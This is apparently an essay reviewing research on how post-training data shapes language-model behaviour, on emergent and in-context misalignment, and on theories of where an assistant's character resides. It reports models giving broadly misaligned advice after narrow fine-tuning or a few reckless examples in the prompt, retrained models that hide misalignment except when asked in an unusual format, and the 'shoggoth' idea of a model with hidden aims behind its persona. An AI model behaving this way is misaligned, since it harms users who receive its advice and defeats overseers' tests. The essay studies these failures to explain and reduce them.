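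Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn whatever else the examples in a dataset happen to share. The developers of the assistant Tülu 3 released all of its post-training data, in which the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85 percent of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model sometimes writes code for people who use formal language but haven't asked for code.

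The contexts that trigger a trained behavior can be very specific. Claude Haiku 4.5 often denies that a correct sum is true, then gives the same sum as the right answer. Murray and colleagues asked it whether 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It said no every time to "Is this true: 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The denials therefore don't seem to reflect a belief about arithmetic, and a test that used only one of these two wordings would give a misleading rate of denial.

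In about 250 of Tülu 3's training examples, the user asks when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply rejects the claim. The model learned to reject claims in this format even when they were true, including the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples from the training data, or adding examples with true claims, reduced the error.

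Murray and colleagues then put other exchanges before the question. Correct answers, exchanges from an unrelated dataset and even examples of rejection all lowered the rate of false rejections. Adding more examples of rejection raised the rate again, but with ten it was still lower than with a single example of the correct behavior, and well below the rate with no prior exchanges.

This doesn't fit the formula for how examples outweigh training. In that formula, each example of a behavior adds to its log-odds, and the trained prior, b, is the same for all prompts. Here the prior seems to be high for a bare question and much lower once anything comes before it. Murray and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the model learned the format only from isolated questions, never from ones later in a conversation.

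Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude also greatly reduced these failures in Claude models but didn't eliminate them. The extra text alone may make the context different enough from those in which the model learned the habit, or the detailed guidance in the prompts may help. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, tests that send bare questions to a model can overstate how often the behavior will appear in a product with a long system prompt.

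Training can also make a behavior appear in contexts where it doesn't belong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on replies that were appropriate in their context, then tested the models in settings where the same behavior was wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. Checking each training example would not have revealed the problem, because every example was appropriate in its own context.

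### Broad misalignment from a few examples in the prompt

Narrow bad examples in the context can also cause broad misalignment, without any training. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported this and attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, asked whether the harmful text alone causes the misalignment or whether it matters how the prompt presents that text.

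In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. One version presented the advice as answers to earlier questions and left a space for the model to answer the next one. The other presented the same answers as documents to consult. With the documents, the model gave misaligned replies less than 1 percent of the time. With the question-and-answer format, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for money and 31.6 points higher for sports.

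One test question came from someone lonely after moving abroad. After the questions and answers, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

Copying from a similar example can't easily explain this. On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, Liu and colleagues still found a rate of 28.6 percent after financial examples, compared with 1.1 percent after documents. Something about how the model answers in general had changed for that conversation.

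Further tests showed that misalignment required both the harmful advice and an invitation to continue it. When Gemini was instructed to continue in the style of the text, more than half of its replies were misaligned, even when the advice was presented as documents. The same instruction with harmless documents produced no misaligned replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly ordinary instruction-following, since a model told to imitate reckless text should become reckless. The result with plain questions and answers is more interesting because those prompts contained no instruction to imitate.

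Most other models didn't react this way. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps of 10.9 points after financial advice and 12.5 after false claims. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened after that because the model refused more often. This again departs from the smooth rise the Bayesian formula predicts and suggests that a long run of bad advice also makes it easier for the model to detect that something is wrong.

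### Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

In a susceptible model, eight examples in the prompt can have about as large an effect as thousands in training. Gemini's rate of around 30 percent is higher than the 20 percent that Betley and colleagues found on their eight questions after fine-tuning GPT-4o. The models, questions and data all differ, so this doesn't show that prompting is stronger. Fine-tuning does appear to affect more models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models and seven changed to some degree, whereas the prompt examples clearly affected only two of the models that Liu and colleagues tried.

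The examples stop affecting the model once they leave the context, whereas fine-tuned tendencies return in any conversation whose context triggers them. The effect of the examples is also easier to cancel. When Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence, misaligned replies to the explicit requests for imitation fell from 40–56 percent to zero in 105 trials of each kind. They didn't test more determined attempts to get around such a message. A system prompt can also hold back a fine-tuned tendency, but it did so less completely in the one comparable case. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, and a system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered acceptance from 100 to 26.2 percent.

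Properly reversing the effect of fine-tuning takes more training, though not necessarily on data that matches the original. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that retraining a misaligned model on good examples of one task also reduced its misalignment on others. It is hard to know when to stop retraining, whereas someone who removes eight bad examples from a prompt can see that they are gone. After GPT-4o has been fine-tuned on insecure code and then retrained, it can show no misalignment on all eight standard questions and still give misaligned answers when asked to write them as a Python string.

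## Competing accounts of where an assistant's character resides

A GPT-4o model that once wrote insecure code can seem harmless after retraining, yet behave badly when a user asks for answers in the form of a Python string. Its bad character may have stayed in the weights, or the weights may hold many possible characters, and the request makes a bad one more likely. Marks and colleagues develop the second idea in the persona selection model. They say that it isn't original to them, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

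### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, pre-training on text by and about many kinds of people teaches a language model to simulate many characters. To continue a story about a man who wants the same job as his former colleague, for example, a model has to represent what he wants and what he might do to get it. In this account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply y to a request x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x with y.

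We can illustrate this by adding a careless character to the earlier mixture of a villain and an ordinary assistant. Suppose the model starts out 95 percent sure that the Assistant is helpful, with 4 percent on careless and 1 percent on malicious. Asked for ordinary code, the helpful character leaves a security flaw 2 percent of the time, the careless one 30 percent and the malicious one 60 percent. By Bayes' theorem, one flawed answer gives

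P(malicious | flaw) = (0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.60) = 0.006 ÷ 0.037 = 16%

| Character | Before training | After one flaw | After three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 51% | 0.2% |
| Careless | 4% | 32% | 33% |
| Malicious | 1% | 16% | 67% |

Carelessness explains a few flaws in code better than malice does, but a careless programmer often gets things right, so an unbroken run of flaws eventually points to malice. This may partly explain why models trained on flawed code give malicious answers on other tasks.

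Real training can't follow this calculation exactly. By that calculation, ten flaws would make the malicious character more than 99 percent probable, but after training on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions only 20 percent of the time. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply updates a model's beliefs about who is speaking.

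Other results fit the general idea. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it replied in German without having been given any examples of German replies. The variety of paraphrases may explain why this worked when Saka's repetition of a single sentence did not.

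Evidence from inside the models also indicates that post-training reuses much of what pre-training provides. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1 percent of the features were specific to the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotion equally well from the activations of base and post-trained models. However, post-training could use this material for something other than a character. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would tend to overlook the new ones.

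### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures of the language model itself. In one, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has aims of its own and might drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody could predict this by studying the Assistant. In the other, it is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no aims, and any goals in its output belong to the simulated characters. If the second picture is right, a developer could make the system safe by ensuring the Assistant has good intentions.

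Other accounts fall in between. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a liar. Or it could usually portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither Alice nor Bob lies, but the user still gets a false impression. A developer who checked only whether each character is honest would miss the problem.

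One experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. A user's message offered two tasks, one the model liked and a harmful one it disliked, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. The message broke off just before the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote the side assigned to the task it liked 88 percent of the time and the other side 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

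So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own responses. This could be because the model itself acquired the preferences, as in the shoggoth picture, or because the Assistant's traits spread to other characters, as in the operating-system picture. But post-trained models mostly behave like base models outside the chat format, which is evidence against the shoggoth picture. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as a fragment of a data file, and it's hard to see a hidden agenda in that.

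The balance could change as post-training grows. Training can produce goal-directed behavior without personas, since networks that start with random weights can learn superhuman chess from rewards alone. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, but they think it could in the future.

### Earlier role-play views

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot plays characters with no true self behind them, and that it is "role-play all the way down". They also thought the comparison with an actor goes too far, because an actor has studied a particular part in advance, whereas a language model maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation continues.

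"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer every question consistently without having picked one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers. Likewise, ten courteous messages from a chatbot may leave open whether its character is also patient or brave.

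Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, which have no strongly trained default. Later writers give the assistant persona more importance. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the view that post-training and system prompts shape a helpful persona whose behavior the model predicts by default. It cites the blogger nostalgebraist's essay "the void" (2025) and the persona selection model for this view.

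Models can also commit to something before it appears in the text. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Claude had to rhyme with "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line that ended with it. Planning one line of verse is not evidence of a fixed personality, but it shows that a model's state can be more definite than the text it has written so far.

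### Three accounts and their predictions

Philosophers who write about this mostly ask where an AI's mind is located, if it has one. Most of their answers also apply to character, though character as used here requires much less than a mind.

The first account is that character is a stable property of the weights. Beckmann and Butlin's "model-persona view" is close to this. It holds that a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces behavior when a particular persona is active, so one model could contain several minds. They imagine a user who becomes attached to Aura, a persona that claims to be conscious, then loses the account and gets the same model to adopt the persona again. It seems natural to say that the user has to some extent recovered Aura. Beckmann and Butlin consider this view a serious candidate but don't settle on it.

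Most of the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin discuss reject the simpler view that the mind is the whole model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects to the whole-model view because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. The last is the most relevant to character, and the model-persona view answers it by attributing consistency to each persona instead of to the model. If training made every persona but the Assistant inaccessible, the model-persona view and the whole-model view would coincide.

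On the second account, the weights make a persona likely, and the context can replace it. This is the persona selection model's position, and we can write it as

p(y | x; w) = Σₖ P(k | x; w) · p(y | k, x; w)

where k ranges over personas. The weights determine both how likely each persona is in a given context and how the model writes as that persona. The closest philosophical view is what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, on which a complete change of persona during a conversation replaces one mind with another. An awkward consequence is that the new mind begins with access to everything that the old one left behind in the conversation. They don't settle on this view either.

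On the third account, character exists only in a running conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a version in which characters emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. They compare a character to a glider in the Game of Life, a shape that travels across a grid of squares that only switch on and off. Predicting the grid efficiently requires referring to the glider, and they argue that predicting a conversation likewise requires attributing beliefs and desires to the character. Jonathan Birch, their main opponent, regards the lasting character as an illusion, partly because different data centers may process successive messages.

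Keeling and Street admit that two people playing Dungeons & Dragons don't create two extra minds, because the players' own minds explain the game more simply. They argue that conversations with language models are different. But if post-training gives a model preferences that also show up outside the Assistant's lines, as the coin-flip result suggests, an explanation in terms of the model might be simpler for those conversations too.

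The accounts make different predictions about three situations.

| Where character resides | A hostile prompt makes the assistant cruel | The user starts a new conversation | A different model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Signs of the original character remain | The same character returns | The character changes |
| In a persona the weights make likely | Another persona takes over for now | The default persona usually returns | The new model's defaults and the conversation both matter |
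| In the running conversation | The character changes | A new character forms, perhaps a similar one | The character can continue |

An assistant's character may or may not persist when the model takes on another persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite a finding that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. A new conversation provides little evidence about whether the character is the same or only similar, because we would expect the same replies in either case.

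The third situation is more informative. When Maiya and colleagues inserted a reply from the original model into a conversation, their trained models mostly returned to their trained character. This is evidence against the view that character simply carries over from the conversation, though one reply is a very short conversation. In Ko and Geiping's debates, however, most models moved toward their partner's style. Together, these results fit the second account best.

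Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona carries over from one message to the next. As a model processes text, it stores some of its activations for later use. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and shifted the stored activations for its past replies toward the assistant persona, leaving the words unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the shifted ones. The experiment is preliminary and covers one conversation, but it suggests that the model's current persona depends partly on its earlier internal states.

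Asking the model which account is correct doesn't help much, because its answer can change with the conversation. In excerpts from *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a Claude model described each instance of itself as a one-time performance when discussing a single conversation, but when the user mentioned another instance in a second window, it described the two as equally valid expressions of "Claudeness".

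### Evidence from persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning both makes a bad persona more likely and damages the model's ability to represent different personas and portray them consistently. In the formula, it would change both P(k | x; w) and p(y | k, x; w). If it changed only P(k | x; w), a model told to play someone else should play that person about as well as before. Arora and colleagues drew a similar distinction between lowering the prior on a pattern and damaging the model's knowledge of it.

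Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained separate copies on secure code. Each model then answered 30 questions about moral values while playing each of 100 personas. It answered every question ten times on a scale from 0 to 5, with little sampling randomness.

Answers became more extreme after fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Answers also became less consistent. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the typical spread among repeated answers, fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code, so the spread grew about fourfold. But it also fell by 60 percent after secure code, so harmless fine-tuning accounts for much of the loss.

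Training on insecure code did seem to add a different kind of instability. After training on secure code, when repeated answers varied, they mostly differed by a single point. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, its answers differed by four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code. General damage to the models probably isn't the cause, since none of the four lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test. Two Qwen models also lost more consistency after training on harmful advice (38 to 47 percent) than after training on good medical advice (26 percent).

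It is less clear that the models became worse at keeping personas distinct. After training on insecure code, different personas' average answers moved further apart, by 70 percent on average, because answers moved to the ends of the scale. They would have moved closer together if every persona had turned into the same villain. But in one Qwen model, activations varied along fewer directions across persona prompts after training on insecure code than before it or after training on secure code, though this result comes from a single training run of each kind. The personas seem to have become cruder without merging into one.

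These results count against any version of the second account in which fine-tuning selects among finished characters and leaves them intact. They fit better with the persona selection model, in which training refines characters as well as selecting them, though that model didn't specifically predict this damage. Costa and Vicente expect that a shift toward a bad persona and damage to the whole range of personas can happen together.

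### The arguments from replacement and from editing

A hostile prompt can make a polite assistant rude, and so can fine-tuning. One could argue from the prompt's effect that the assistant's politeness is not in the weights, and from fine-tuning's effect that it is. These arguments cannot both be valid, because both effects can occur in the same assistant, and its politeness cannot be both in the weights and not in them.

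The argument from replacement would also wrongly imply that a model's weights contain no English, because English disappears from its replies when a user tells it to write only in French. The weights also determine how the model responds to the hostile prompt, and the politeness usually comes back in the next conversation. Replacement does show that the assistant isn't polite in every context.

The argument from editing has a similar fault, and Costa and Vicente's experiment is a good counterexample. Their prompts named the 100 personas, yet fine-tuning changed how the models portrayed them. The argument would place even a character that a user invented a minute ago in the weights, if fine-tuning could spoil the model's portrayal of it. Every reply depends on the weights, so changing them enough will change almost any behavior. An edit that removed politeness and affected little else would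 be better evidence that the weights store politeness in particular, but it wouldn't show that the politeness persists when the context changes.

Each argument relies on an unstated premise about how much change a character can survive. The first needs it to be true that a character in the weights would survive the hostile prompt, and the second that a character outside the weights would survive the fine-tuning. We have no reason to accept either premise without a standard for what counts as the same character.

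Human cases don't provide a standard for how much a character can change and still be the same character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but we normally regard him as the same person before and after. His case suggests only that a person can survive a drastic change of character.

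One possible standard comes from Beckmann and Butlin, who propose that the space of personas contains distinct regions that a model tends to enter and does not easily leave. Movement within a region would be like a change of mood, and leaving it would be a change of persona. They see partial evidence for three regions, belonging to the assistant, the evil persona and Aura. But nobody has shown that the regions have clear boundaries. In the *Assistant Axis* conversations, the latest user message largely predicted where the next reply would fall, which looks more like continuous movement than settling into a region.

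A standard based on behavior is easier to apply, but someone has to choose the threshold and the test conditions. Suppose a model counts as having a polite character if at least 80 percent of its replies are polite. Models A and B from the earlier example both pass under neutral prompts, but only B passes under hostile ones. A company that lets strangers talk to its assistant will care most about hostile prompts, and one that lets customers fine-tune its model has to decide how much training the character should withstand.
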